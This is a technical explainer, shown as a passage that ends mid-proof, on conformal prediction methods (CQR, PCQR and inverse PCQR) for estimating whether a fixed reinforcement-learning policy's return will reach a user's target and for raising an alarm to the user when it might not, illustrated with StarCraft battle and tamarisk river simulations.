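# Conformal prediction of whether a policy will reach its performance target, and when to raise an alarm

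## The prediction task and the statistics it uses

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that attach error bounds to a predictive model's output. They work with any model, even an inaccurate one, and the bounds hold at any sample size, as long as the new case comes from the same source as the cases used to check the model. Usually, the user picks a confidence level, such as 90%, and gets an interval that will contain the unknown number 90% of the time.

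The user of an autonomous system often starts from the interval instead. For example, a land manager wants the total cost of a programme to stay within a certain range, and needs to know how likely that is while the system is still working. *Will My Robot Achieve My Goals?* (Guyer and Dietterich, 2022) reverses conformal prediction to compute this probability from the interval, and proposes that the system alert its user when the probability drops too low.

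### The task and the autonomy contract

The setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of acting step by step under uncertainty. At each step, the agent takes an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state. The probabilities of the reward and the new state depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. Here the agent has stopped learning, so its policy is fixed, and the task is to predict how well it will perform.

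One run of the policy, from a starting state $s_0$ to a fixed horizon of $H$ steps, is an episode. It yields rewards $r_0, \dots, r_{H-1}$, and their sum is the return. The user names a target interval $[y^-, y^+]$ for the return. At every step $t$ from 0 to $H-1$ the agent has to estimate

$$P\big(y^- \le r_0 + \cdots + r_{H-1} \le y^+ \;\big|\; s_t\big).$$

By step $t$ the agent already knows part of that sum, the reward $b_t$ collected so far. The return is in the target range exactly when the reward-to-go (the reward still to come) is in $[y^- - b_t,\; y^+ - b_t]$. If the target is 2 to 10 and the agent has collected 3 by step 20, the remaining steps must add between −1 and 7. Guyer and Dietterich shift the target this way at each step, so their model only has to predict future rewards. The method would also work for any other number that summarizes the run at step $H$, such as the energy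 used.

Guyer and Dietterich call the arrangement an "autonomy contract". The system acts alone but must report back if the probability of success falls below an agreed level (0.99 in their example). The report has to rest on a prediction, because at step $H$ the return is final and can't be changed. The report can go to a person or, in a larger control system, to a higher-level policy that decides what to do next.

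The estimate describes what will happen if the policy keeps running without intervention. Once the user intervenes to change the outcome, the estimate no longer applies.

### A battle and a river

Two simulated tasks recur throughout the work on this method. *Conformal Prediction Intervals for Markov Decision Process Trajectories* (Dietterich and Hostetler, 2022) describes both most fully.

The first is a small battle in the video game StarCraft 2, with $H = 57$. A Blue team starts with 5 to 20 units and a Red team with 5 to 10, with every number in each range equally likely. Blue follows a simple policy of advancing all units toward Red. The teams come within range around step 5, when the game's built-in combat logic takes over. Blue earns +1 for each Red unit destroyed and −1 for each Blue unit lost.

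At step 14 Red receives reinforcements. The simulator first draws a ceiling $N$ uniformly from 0 to 15, then draws the number of new units uniformly from 0 to $N$. The average is 3.75 units, but more than one time in five no units arrive, and about one time in eleven at least ten do. A good forecast must allow for all of these cases before step 14, and it can change sharply just afterward.

After an alarm, the user might send Blue reinforcements or other resources, but the time to do so can run out long before $H$. In one battle that Dietterich and Hostetler describe, each side began with 9 units and Red received 4 more at step 14. Blue destroyed some of the new units, then lost the battle at about step 26. An alarm at step 15 would have left about 11 steps to help, but one at step 30 would have been too late, even though 27 steps remained before the horizon.

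The river task concerns tamarisk, an invasive tree that has spread along rivers in the western United States since the late nineteenth century. The simulated river network has seven edges in a balanced binary tree, and $H = 50$. Each edge is empty, holds a native tree or holds a tamarisk, and its starting state is drawn uniformly at random from these three. At every step the agent chooses one of four actions for each edge: do nothing, eradicate a tamarisk, plant a native tree, or eradicate and then plant. Actions cost money, every invaded edge adds a cost at each step, and a budget caps the spending per step. Rewards are negative costs, so the return is never above zero.

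*Reinforcement Learning Prediction Intervals with Guaranteed Fidelity*, a set of slides by Dietterich and Hostetler on the same work, gives the budget as one action on one edge per step, so a fully invaded network needs at least seven steps of treatment. The fixed policy therefore follows a list of priorities. It first plants natives on empty edges in the middle of the tree, then eradicates tamarisk at the top, because seeds from upstream spread most effectively, and then turns to the bottom edge and to invaded edges in the middle.

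Chance also matters a lot here, since trees die and seeds take hold at random. In one run that Dietterich and Hostetler report, the network began with six tamarisks and one native tree. Six natives died during the treatment and tamarisks replaced them, one edge needed four treatments, and the policy cleared the river only at step 12. With an early warning of such a run, the manager could ask for a larger budget. Dietterich and Hostetler, writing about a forecast made before the start, also mention borrowing money to spend more in the early steps and less later, or deciding the river is not worth the cost and funding other conservation work.

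### Describing an uncertain return

Let $Y$ be the return, or the reward-to-go, from some state $s$. The conditional cumulative distribution function, or conditional CDF, gives the probability that $Y$ is at most $y$:

$$F(y \mid s) = P(Y \le y \mid s).$$

If the agent had the exact $F$, it could calculate the probability that a continuous outcome lands in the target as $F(y^+ \mid s) - F(y^- \mid s)$. For example, if the target is 2 to 10, with $F(2 \mid s) = 0.15$ and $F(10 \mid s) = 0.90$, the probability is 0.75.

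The quantile function $Q(\alpha \mid s)$ maps probabilities back to outcomes. It is the smallest $y$ for which $F(y \mid s) \ge \alpha$. In the same example, $Q(0.15 \mid s)$ is 2, and an 80% interval for the outcome runs from $Q(0.1 \mid s)$ to $Q(0.9 \mid s)$.

The prediction task concerns the return that a particular episode will produce, not the average return over many episodes. Dietterich and Hostetler point out that most earlier work on error bounds for MDPs dealt with the average, which the field calls the value function. Suppose that from some state a battle ends at −8 or +12 with equal odds. The mean is 2, which is inside a target of 0 to 5, but no battle from that state will hit the target. A confidence interval for the mean normally shrinks toward a point as data accumulate, but a prediction interval for the actual return does not, because nobody can tell from past data how many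 reinforcements Red will get next time.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves a theorem about inputs that vary continuously, so that no exact value has positive probability. If a procedure's interval contains the conditional mean with probability at least 90% whatever the distribution of the data, then it must also contain the actual outcome with probability at least 90%. The narrow interval for the mean therefore depends on assumptions, such as smoothness, that conformal prediction does not need.

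### Fitting quantiles, and why the fit carries no guarantee

In practice nobody hands the agent $F$, and a model has to estimate it from past episodes. Quantile regression is the classical way. Ordinary regression penalizes squared errors and so ends up predicting means. Quantile regression replaces the squared error with the pinball loss, which for a target quantile $\alpha$, an outcome $y$ and a prediction $\hat y$ is

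$$L_\alpha = \max\big\{\alpha\,(y - \hat y),\; (1-\alpha)\,(\hat y - y)\big\}.$$

The first term counts when the prediction is too low, the second when it is too high. For $\alpha = 0.9$, predicting one unit too low costs 0.9 and predicting one unit too high costs 0.1, so the best prediction sits high. To see exactly how high, nudge $\hat y$ upward. When the outcome lies above the prediction, which happens with probability $1 - F(\hat y)$, the loss falls at rate $\alpha$. When it lies below, the loss rises at rate $1 - \alpha$. The expected loss therefore changes at rate

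$$(1-\alpha)F(\hat y) - \alpha\,(1 - F(\hat y)) = F(\hat y) - \alpha,$$

and this is zero exactly where $F(\hat y) = \alpha$, at the $\alpha$-quantile.

Other models estimate quantiles without this loss. The experiments on both tasks use quantile regression forests, which weight each training episode by its similarity to a new state, as measured by the trees, and compute quantiles from the weighted outcomes. The total weight on outcomes at or below a given value is the estimated CDF, $\hat F$, at that value.

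Plugging $\hat F$ into the subtraction is not enough, because $\hat F$ can be wrong by an unknown amount. Training minimizes the loss averaged over all the training data, so a model can improve on some states while getting worse on others, and a flexible model can fit its training episodes far better than new ones. Existing mathematical results show that, under regularity conditions, certain models approach the true quantiles as the data grow without limit, but they give no error bound for 2,500 episodes.

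Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, measured how inaccurate raw quantiles can be. Across eleven standard datasets, intervals meant to cover 90% of outcomes covered 88.51% on average when a neural network supplied the quantiles and 92.62% when a random forest did. The paper also cites work in which neural-network intervals with a nominal coverage of 95% covered well under half of outcomes. Even the neural network's average shortfall of about 1.5 percentage points would be serious under an autonomy contract at 0.99, which allows only one percentage point of failure.

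Distributional reinforcement learning has the same weakness. It learns the full distribution of the return for each state, typically by adjusting the state's estimated quantiles toward the reward just received plus the next state's estimated quantiles. Because each update relies on other estimates, the estimates can converge without being accurate. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (Gan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) notes that one prominent algorithm of this kind converges with finitely many states and actions, but that the limit need not be the true distribution of returns. With continuous states, the algorithm also needs an approximating model, which can be misspecified.

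Gan and colleagues correct this with conformal prediction for problems without a fixed horizon. The full return in such problems cannot be observed because it never finishes accumulating, so they have to estimate its tail with the model they are checking, and their coverage bounds are asymptotic. The finite-horizon task avoids these limitations, since with a fixed $H$ we can observe the full return of every past episode.

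### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction corrects a fitted model by checking it on data it has never seen. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give a recipe that, for predicting a return at 90% confidence, comes to this:

1. Fit any model on one part of the episodes, the training set.
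2. Choose a score that measures how badly a prediction misses, for instance the absolute difference between the predicted and the actual return.
3. Compute the score on $n$ held-out episodes, the calibration set, and sort the scores.
4. Take the score in position $\lceil 0.9\,(n+1) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. The interval for a new episode consists of all returns whose score would be no larger.

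The last step works because of exchangeability. Random quantities are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeable quantities need not be independent. If the $n$ calibration scores and the new episode's unknown score are exchangeable and no two are equal, then, given the set of $n+1$ values, every ordering is equally likely. The new score therefore has probability $1/(n+1)$ of taking each rank, from smallest to largest, regardless of the model or the distribution.

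Take $n = 9$, and suppose the nine calibration errors, in order, are

0.4, 0.9, 1.1, 1.6, 2.0, 2.3, 3.1, 3.8, 5.2.

The tenth error is equally likely to fall in any of ten places: below 0.4, in one of the eight gaps, or above 5.2. So it is at most 3.8 with probability 8/10 and at most 5.2 with probability 9/10. If the model predicts a return of 4, the 80% interval is 4 ± 3.8, or 0.2 to 7.8, and the 90% interval is −1.2 to 9.2. These probabilities are averages over draws of all ten episodes. Once the first nine errors are known, the ten places are no longer equally likely, and nobody knows by how much their probabilities differ.

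The example also shows the purpose of the "+1". An error bound of 5.2 covers all nine calibration episodes, but its coverage for a new episode is 90%. Coverage of 95% would require a tenth score, and there are only nine, so the only valid interval is unbounded. A finite 99% interval needs at least 99 calibration episodes.

For levels in between, the rounding gives more coverage than requested. A request for 85% again selects the ninth score and gives 90%. If there are no ties, the excess is less than $1/(n+1)$, so it hardly matters with thousands of episodes. Ties do occur in StarCraft, where every reward is a whole number. Guyer and Dietterich break them by adding a random amount, at most five millionths, to the last reward of each episode.

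The calibration episodes must stay out of the training set. A model's errors on its training episodes tend to be smaller than its errors on new ones. If the calibration set included training episodes, the error on a new episode would rank near the top far too often, and the argument would no longer hold.

### Why each step needs its own scores

Whole episodes satisfy the requirement. Each starts from a state drawn independently from the same distribution and follows the same policy in the same simulator, so the episodes are independent and identically distributed, and shuffling them does not change their joint distribution.

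The steps within an episode, by contrast, have a direction, since units that die at step 20 are still dead at step 21. Suppose the prediction errors from all steps of all calibration battles were pooled. In the battle that Blue lost around step 26, the fighting was over for more than half of the 57 steps, and a sensible model would predict the reward-to-go in those steps with almost no error. The pool would contain thousands of such tiny errors, so a new battle at step 5, with the reinforcements still to come, would get an interval that is much too narrow.

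*Conformal Predictions under Markovian Data* (2024) applies split conformal prediction to the successive states of a single Markov chain and bounds the loss of coverage. The loss becomes negligible only when the calibration data contain many more steps than the chain's mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps until its state barely depends on where it started. The bound therefore gives little assurance for a 57-step battle whose outcome depends heavily on its opening line-up.

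Guyer and Dietterich avoid the problem by treating each step $t$ separately. From each calibration episode they take one pair, consisting of the state at step $t$ and the reward-to-go from step $t$. The episodes are exchangeable and each pair is the same function of its episode, so the pairs are exchangeable too, including the new episode's pair at step $t$. The same 2,500 calibration episodes therefore provide 2,500 scores for each step, and they fit a separate model at each step.

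Scores at neighbouring steps come from the same episodes and are strongly related. The argument still holds at any single step, but the guarantee therefore applies to only one step at a time. It does not directly imply that all the estimates in an episode are correct together, which matters for an alarm that checks every step.

### The forward and the backward problem

Split conformal prediction in its usual form solves what Guyer and Dietterich call the forward problem, which is to find an interval for a fixed confidence level. The autonomy contract requires the backward problem, in which the user fixes the interval and the agent finds the probability.

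Reversing the recipe to get a probability from a target interval works only if the interval is centred on the prediction. In the example with nine scores, the prediction is 4, and a target of 0.2 to 7.8 matches the eighth score exactly, which suggests a probability of 80%. A target of 2 to 10 is centred on 6, so no confidence level will produce it. The widths are also a problem, because the margin of ±3.8 is the same for a battle of twenty units against five as for an even fight, though the two are surely not equally predictable.

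Romano and colleagues' conformalized quantile regression (CQR) fixes both of these defects in the forward direction. It starts from predicted quantiles, which can be lopsided and can vary with the state, and then widens or narrows the interval between them. Reversing it can still fail, because Guyer and Dietterich construct a case in which CQR returns the same interval for 80% and 90% confidence. A user who supplied that interval as a target would not get back a single probability.

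## From prediction intervals to an invertible method

*Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls CQR one of the most popular conformal methods. CQR moves both of its predicted quantiles by the same distance, so no one can reliably invert it.

Let $x$ be the agent's state at a given step, $y$ the reward-to-go from that state, and $\delta$ the miss rate the user accepts, so a 90% interval has $\delta = 0.1$.

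### How CQR corrects predicted quantiles

The procedure has four steps:

1. On the training set, fit a lower quantile $\hat Q(\delta/2 \mid x)$ and an upper quantile $\hat Q(1-\delta/2 \mid x)$. For a 90% interval these are the 5% and 95% quantiles.
2. Give each of the $n$ calibration episodes the score $E_i = \max\{\hat Q(\delta/2 \mid x_i) - y_i,\; y_i - \hat Q(1-\delta/2 \mid x_i)\}$.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position $\lceil (1-\delta)(n+1) \rceil$. Call it $c_\delta$.
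4. For a new state $x$, report the interval $[\hat Q(\delta/2 \mid x) - c_\delta,\; \hat Q(1-\delta/2 \mid x) + c_\delta]$.

The score is the distance from the outcome to the nearer predicted quantile, with a negative sign if the outcome lies inside the interval. If the predicted quantiles are 10 and 30, an outcome of 33 scores 3, an outcome of 28 scores −2, and an outcome of 20 scores −10. When too many calibration outcomes fall outside the raw interval, $c_\delta$ is positive and the interval widens, but when the raw interval is too wide, $c_\delta$ is negative and the interval shrinks.

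Romano and colleagues prove that if the calibration pairs and the new pair are exchangeable, the corrected interval contains the new outcome with probability at least $1-\delta$. If no two scores are equal, the probability is also at most $1-\delta+1/(n+1)$. An outcome lies in the corrected interval exactly when its score is at most $c_\delta$, so the ranking argument for split conformal prediction applies unchanged. The probability is again an average over calibration sets and new episodes.

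The ability to shrink intervals matters in practice. Across the eleven datasets, raw 90% intervals from random forests were too wide, with an average length of 2.23 in units of the average size of the outcome. CQR with the same kind of forest reduced the average length to 1.41 and still covered 90.33% of outcomes. Part of the reduction came from tuning the forest's quantile levels by cross-validation. Ordinary split conformal intervals around a random forest's mean prediction had an average length of 2.24.

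Because a single number moves both ends of the interval, the theorem doesn't guarantee how the misses are split between the two sides. The full 10% could be returns below the interval, which are the misses that would matter to a land manager worried about cost. Romano and colleagues also give a version that corrects each end separately and limits the misses on each side. With neural networks, this version raised the average interval length from 1.40 to 1.58.

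### One interval at two confidence levels

The case that Guyer and Dietterich constructed against inverting CQR is easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose that in some state the model predicts these quantiles:

| Level | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted quantile | 10 | 12 | 28 | 30 |

Suppose also that on the calibration set the raw 90% intervals cover too much and the raw 80% intervals too little, so the corrections are −1 and +1. The 90% interval shrinks from [10, 30] to [11, 29], and the 80% interval grows from [12, 28] to [11, 29]. If the user's target is 11 to 29, it matches both intervals, so the confidence level could be either 80% or 90%.

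Nine calibration episodes are enough to produce these corrections. In this example, two of them start from a state with a wider forecast, whose four quantiles are 0, 8, 32 and 40, and their outcomes are 33 and 39. The other seven outcomes fall inside their raw 80% intervals. At the 90% level, CQR uses the largest of the nine scores, which is 39 − 40 = −1. At the 80% level, it uses the second largest, which is 33 − 32 = +1.

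Both coverage guarantees still hold, because they apply to coverage averaged over states. In the wide state, the corrected 80% interval is [7, 33] and the 90% interval is [1, 39]. The narrow state has the same interval at both levels, so all the additional coverage at the 90% level comes from the wide state.

A short derivation shows that this kind of collision depends on states having differently spaced quantiles. CQR moves both ends by the same amount, so the two intervals can coincide only if the gap between the 5% and 10% quantiles equals the gap between the 90% and 95% quantiles. Call this gap $g$, and suppose it is the same in every state. Then each episode's score at the 90% level is its score at the 80% level minus $g$, and both lists of scores have the same order. The 90% correction sits at a later position in that order than the 80% correction. Without ties, the score there is strictly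 larger, so

$$c_{0.1} > c_{0.2} - g.$$

The 90% interval therefore extends beyond the 80% interval at both ends. (The two positions always differ if there are at least nine calibration episodes, which a finite 90% interval requires.) The inequality also holds if the gaps vary but no calibration state has a gap larger than $g$. So a collision requires at least one calibration state with a larger gap than the new state's, as in the example.

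That condition is easy to meet, since the spread of outcomes usually varies between states.

Larger corrections can even reverse the order of the intervals. With −2 and +2 in place of −1 and +1, the narrow state would get [12, 28] at 90% and [10, 30] at 80%. *Nonparametric Quantile Regression* (2022) presents a version of CQR whose neural networks never predict a lower quantile above a higher one. This solves a different problem, since the predicted quantiles in the example are already in order and the correction causes the reversal.

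### Correcting the probability instead of the outcome

Guyer and Dietterich's remedy is to make the correction on the probability scale. They call the method probability-space conformalized quantile regression (PCQR). It uses the estimated rank of an outcome, $\hat F(y \mid x)$, which is the probability the model gave to outcomes no larger than the one that occurred. The score is the distance of this rank from the middle:

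$$S(x, y) = \left|\tfrac12 - \hat F(y \mid x)\right|.$$

An outcome at the predicted median scores 0. An outcome with an estimated rank of 0.97 scores 0.47, and so does one with a rank of 0.03. PCQR sorts the calibration scores, takes the one in position $\lceil (1-\delta)(n+1) \rceil$ as $s$, and reports

$$\left[\hat Q\big(\tfrac12 - s \mid x\big),\; \hat Q\big(\tfrac12 + s \mid x\big)\right].$$

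For a 90% interval and a model with no errors, $s$ would be close to 0.45, and the interval would run from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile. If the model is overconfident, $s$ might be 0.48, which would widen the interval to run from the 2% quantile to the 98% quantile. CQR keeps the 5% and 95% quantiles and shifts their values, whereas PCQR selects the pair of predicted quantiles that covers enough of the calibration set without shifting their values.

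In the example with nine episodes, suppose the predicted CDF rises in a straight line between the listed quantiles. The outcomes 33 and 39 in the wide state then have ranks of about 0.906 and 0.944, so $s$ is 0.406 at the 80% level and 0.444 at the 90% level. PCQR separates the levels in both states:

| State | CQR, 80% | CQR, 90% | PCQR, 80% | PCQR, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow forecast | 11 to 29 | 11 to 29 | 11.75 to 28.25 | 10.25 to 29.75 |
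| Wide forecast | 7 to 33 | 1 to 39 | 7 to 33 | 1 to 39 |

The improvement comes from using the same family of intervals at every confidence level. *Nested conformal prediction and quantile out-of-bag ensemble methods* (Gupta, Kuchibhotla and Ramdas, 2019) describes every conformal method as a family of ever larger sets from which the calibration data pick one. CQR's family consists of the two chosen quantiles plus or minus a margin, so the family changes with the confidence level, and the interval at a lower level need not lie inside the interval at a higher one. A method based on ranks has a single family for all levels, the intervals between matching low and high quantiles. Raising the level can only select the same score or a later one from the same sorted list. If $\hat Q$ is strictly increasing and there are no ties, a larger $s$ always gives a wider interval. The one limit is resolution,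 because $n$ calibration episodes supply only $n$ values of $s$, and two levels less than $1/(n+1)$ apart may select the same one.

### The coverage theorem, line by line

Guyer and Dietterich state the guarantee from both sides. Let $S_{(i)}$ be the $i$-th smallest calibration score. Let $I^+$ be the PCQR interval that uses the score in position $\lceil (1-\delta)(n+1) \rceil$, and $I^-$ the interval that uses position $\lfloor (1-\delta)(n+1) \rfloor$, rounded down. If the $n$ calibration pairs and the new pair are exchangeable and no two scores are equal, then

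$$P(y_{n+1} \in I^-) \;\le\; 1-\delta \;\le\; P(y_{n+1} \in I^+).$$

The proof goes as follows.

1. The model has not seen the calibration episodes or the new one, so $S$ is the same fixed function for all $n+1$ pairs. Since the pairs are exchangeable, so are their scores.
2. As in ordinary split conformal prediction, the new score's position $R$ among all $n+1$ is therefore uniform on $1, \dots, n+1$.
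3. The new score is at most $S_{(i)}$ exactly when fewer than $i$ calibration scores lie below it, which means $R \le i$. This has probability $i/(n+1)$.
4. With $i = \lfloor (1-\delta)(n+1) \rfloor$ the probability is at most $1-\delta$. With $i = \lceil (1-\delta)(n+1) \rceil$ it is at least $1-\delta$.
5. A statement about scores becomes a statement about outcomes through this chain of equivalences:

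$$\hat Q(\tfrac12 - s) \le y \le \hat Q(\tfrac12 + s) \iff \tfrac12 - s \le \hat F(y) \le \tfrac12 + s \iff S(x,y) \le s.$$

6. Setting $s$ to the two selected scores gives the two halves of the theorem.

With 2,500 calibration episodes and $\delta = 0.2$, the positions are 2,000 and 2,001, and the coverage probabilities are 79.97% and 80.01%. The two probabilities never differ by more than $1/(n+1)$.

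Guyer and Dietterich assume that $\hat F$ is continuous and strictly increasing. The proof needs both properties, but only in step 5, where it replaces quantiles with ranks. Suppose $\hat F$ jumps from 0.85 to 0.95 at some value $y$, and $s$ is 0.4. The rank of $y$ is 0.95, so its score is 0.45 and it should be outside the interval. But the 90% quantile is $y$ itself, so the interval includes it. Such jumps can push coverage above the upper bound.

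Flat stretches are worse, because they can break the lower bound. In Guyer and Dietterich's experiments, the quantile regression forests have an $\hat F$ that climbs in steps and is flat at 1 above the largest training outcome with nonzero weight. Suppose 2% of outcomes fall above or below the range of the weighted training outcomes. They all have rank 0 or 1, so they all score exactly 0.5, and the tiny noise added to the rewards does not separate them. At the 99% level, the selected score will usually be 0.5. If the software then reports the range from the smallest to the largest weighted outcome, it will cover only about 98% of outcomes. Guyer and Dietterich tested 80% intervals, and their coverage was within half a percentage point of the target. This problem is much more likely to affect an autonomy contract at 0.99.

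Defining the interval directly as all $y$ with $S(x,y) \le s$ avoids the conversion. The lower bound then holds for any $\hat F$, and the set is an interval as long as $\hat F$ never decreases. In the case just described, the set would be the whole number line, which is useless to the user but satisfies the guarantee.

### An earlier method with the same score

Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu (2019) had defined intervals this way two and a half years earlier, in *Distributional conformal prediction*. Their score is also the distance between the estimated rank and one half. They test each candidate value $y$ by treating it as the new outcome and computing the share of all $n+1$ scores, including the candidate's, that are at least as large as the candidate's score. The candidate stays in the interval if this share is greater than $\delta$.

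Their main algorithm refits the model for every candidate, but they also give a split version that fits it once. A candidate passes the split test exactly when its score is at most the score in position $\lceil (1-\delta)(n+1) \rceil$. So if $\hat F$ is continuous and strictly increasing, their split interval is identical to PCQR's $I^+$. Guyer and Dietterich do not cite the paper. *Flexible distribution-free conditional predictive bands using density estimators* (Izbicki, Shimizu and Stern, 2019) proposed a closely related method, Dist-split, a month after Chernozhukov and colleagues.

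Chernozhukov and colleagues explain the appeal of ranks with a small model:

$$Y = X + X\varepsilon,$$

where $X$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon$ is an independent standard normal variable. Given $X$, the outcome has mean $X$ and standard deviation $X$, so it is nearly certain when $X$ is small and very uncertain when $X$ is close to 1. To keep estimation errors out of the picture, they assume the forecaster knows the model exactly.

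A forecaster who uses the absolute error $|Y - X|$ as the score gets the same margin for every $X$. For 90% coverage, the margin is about 0.97. At $X = 0.1$ this is almost ten standard deviations, so the interval almost always contains the outcome. At $X = 1$ it is less than one standard deviation, and the interval contains the outcome only 67% of the time. Coverage averaged over all $X$ is the guaranteed 90%, but it is below 90% for every $X$ above about 0.59.

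The rank of the outcome is $\Phi(\varepsilon)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal CDF. It is uniform between 0 and 1 and does not depend on $X$. A rank within 0.45 of 0.5 means that $\varepsilon$ is between −1.645 and 1.645, so the 90% interval is $X \pm 1.645X$. Its length grows from 0.33 at $X = 0.1$ to 3.29 at $X = 1$, and it covers 90% of outcomes at every $X$.

The same pattern appeared in daily US stock market returns from 1926 to 2019, which Chernozhukov and colleagues predicted from recent volatility. Constant-width 90% intervals covered about 50% of returns when volatility was high, while the coverage of rank-based intervals stayed close to 90%. They measured coverage on the same data they had used to fit the models, so it could be less even on new data.

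The example counts against constant-width intervals, not against CQR. A forecaster with exact quantiles would need no correction, and CQR would return the same interval as the rank-based method. The two differ when the model is wrong. If it predicts a standard deviation of $0.8X$ instead of $X$, the rank-based method corrects the error completely, because $\varepsilon$ alone still determines the rank, and the interval is again $X \pm 1.645X$. CQR adds the same margin of about 0.12 everywhere, which gives roughly 99% coverage at $X = 0.1$ and 85% at $X = 1$. But if the predicted quantiles were too close together by the same distance in every state, CQR's constant shift would correct them exactly, and PCQR generally would not. Guyer and Dietterich left an experimental comparison of the two methods to future work.

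### What PCQR adds

Since the forward method already existed, the new part of Guyer and Dietterich's work is the backward direction and its use on policies.

PCQR can't simply be run in reverse to find the confidence level for a given target range, because the two ends of a PCQR interval always have estimated ranks that add up to 1, such as 0.1 and 0.9. In the narrow state of the earlier example, a target of 12 to 30 has ranks of 0.10 and 0.95, so no confidence level produces it. The ranks always add up to 1 because PCQR's score is the same for a rank of 0.03 as for a rank of 0.97.

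One-sided intervals do not have this difficulty. *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression* (2023) proves that if the rank itself is the score, finding an upper bound on the outcome that holds with a given probability is equivalent to correcting the model's CDF. Inverse PCQR likewise leaves the calibration ranks unchanged and corrects $\hat F$ separately at each end of the target. An anonymous reviewer pointed out to Guyer and Dietterich that this applies the earlier method from *Conformal calibrators* (2019), by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, which corrects entire predicted distributions.

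## Computing the probability that a target is reached

Inverse PCQR corrects the model's CDF at each end of the target, then subtracts the lower value from the upper. Suppose the model gives a 15% chance that the outcome is below the target. If the model were right, about 15% of calibration outcomes would have estimated ranks below 0.15. The agent computes the actual share and uses it in place of the 15%.

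### The algorithm and an example

The first two steps happen once, before deployment:

1. Fit $\hat F$ on the training set.
2. For each of the $n$ calibration episodes, compute the estimated rank of the outcome that occurred, $\alpha_i = \hat F(y_i \mid x_i)$, and sort the ranks.

In a new state $x$ with target $[y^-, y^+]$, the agent then does the following:

3. Evaluate $\hat F(y^- \mid x)$ and $\hat F(y^+ \mid x)$.
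4. Count the calibration ranks strictly below each value. Call the counts $k^-$ and $k^+$.
5. Convert each count $k$ into a value of the calibrated CDF, $F^{cal} = \frac{k}{n+1} + \frac{1}{2n+2}$.
6. Subtract to get the estimate, $F^{cal}(y^+) - F^{cal}(y^-) = \frac{k^+ - k^-}{n+1}$.
7. Take off $\frac{1}{n+1}$ for the lower bound $p^-$, and add it for the upper bound $p^+$.

Take the earlier target of 2 to 10, where the model gives 0.15 at the lower end and 0.90 at the upper end. Suppose the nine calibration ranks are

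0.04, 0.11, 0.19, 0.33, 0.42, 0.58, 0.71, 0.86, 0.95.

| | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Model's CDF | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Calibration ranks below it | 2 | 8 |
| Calibrated CDF | 0.25 | 0.85 |

The raw estimate is 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. The calibrated estimate is 0.60, with bounds of 0.50 and 0.70.

The nine ranks divide the scale from 0 to 1 into ten gaps, and a new outcome's rank is equally likely to fall in any of them. The range from 0.15 to 0.90 contains five whole gaps, from 0.19 to 0.86, and parts of two more. Counting only the whole gaps gives the lower bound, 0.50. Counting the two partial gaps in full gives the upper bound, 0.70, and counting each as a half gives 0.60. If both ends of a target fall in the same gap, the formula for the lower bound gives $-1/(n+1)$, which the agent can report as zero.

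The subtraction makes sense only if $\hat F$ never decreases as $y$ grows. Some estimators violate this condition, so Chernozhukov and colleagues sort the values of such an estimate into increasing order before using it.

Singh, Sarna and colleagues (2023), in *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms*, solve a related inverse problem. They estimate the probability that the outcome falls outside an interval around the model's prediction, and prove that their estimate is at least as high as the true failure probability. Unlike a user's target, which is fixed, this interval moves with the prediction.

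### How many calibration episodes an alarm needs

A cautious agent compares the lower bound with the agreed level. The bound has a ceiling, which follows from the formula. Even if all $n$ calibration ranks lie between the two values of $\hat F$, the difference in counts is $n$ and the lower bound is

$$\frac{n}{n+1} - \frac{1}{n+1} = \frac{n-1}{n+1}.$$

An agent that alerts its user whenever the bound is below 0.99 can stay silent only if $n - 1 \ge 0.99\,(n+1)$, which requires $n \ge 199$ calibration episodes. With 198, it would raise an alarm at every step of every episode, however safe the situation. In general, an alarm level of $1-\varepsilon$ needs at least $2/\varepsilon - 1$ episodes, which is 19 for a level of 0.9 and 1,999 for a level of 0.999.

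These are minimums. Suppose $\hat F$ is perfect and the true probability of success in some state is 0.999. With 199 independent calibration episodes, the agent raises no alarm in that state only if all 199 ranks fall inside a range that contains each rank with probability 0.999. This happens for about 82% of calibration sets, and with the other 18% the agent would raise an alarm over a one-in-a-thousand risk. With 2,500 episodes, the number in Guyer and Dietterich's experiments, up to 23 ranks can fall outside the range without the bound dropping below 0.99.

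A one-sided target needs fewer episodes. Returns in the river task are never above zero, so if a manager only wants to cap the cost, the return cannot exceed the upper end of the target. The agent can therefore use a probability of exactly 1 for that end instead of estimating it from a count. Only the lower end is then uncertain, so the lower bound becomes $(n - k^-)/(n+1)$, and 99 episodes are enough for a level of 0.99. Guyer and Dietterich's formula does not treat this case separately.

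### The calibrated CDF at the outcome that occurs

If $F$ is the true conditional CDF and outcomes are continuous, then $F(Y \mid X)$ is uniform between 0 and 1. One outcome in ten falls in the lowest tenth of its own predicted distribution, and so on for every other fraction. Theorem 2 of Guyer and Dietterich establishes almost the same property for $F^{cal}$. If the $n$ calibration pairs and the new pair are exchangeable and no two of the $n+1$ estimated ranks are equal, then for every $\beta$ between 0 and 1,

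$$\beta - \frac{1}{2n+2} \;<\; P\big(F^{cal}(y_{n+1} \mid x_{n+1}) \le \beta\big) \;\le\; \beta + \frac{1}{2n+2}.$$

The proof begins like the one for PCQR, with ranks in place of scores.

1. The ranks are exchangeable, so without ties the position $R$ of the new rank among all $n+1$ is uniform on $1, \dots, n+1$.
2. Exactly $R-1$ calibration ranks lie below the new one, so
$$F^{cal}(y_{n+1} \mid x_{n+1}) = \frac{R-1}{n+1} + \frac{1}{2n+2} = \frac{2R-1}{2n+2}.$$
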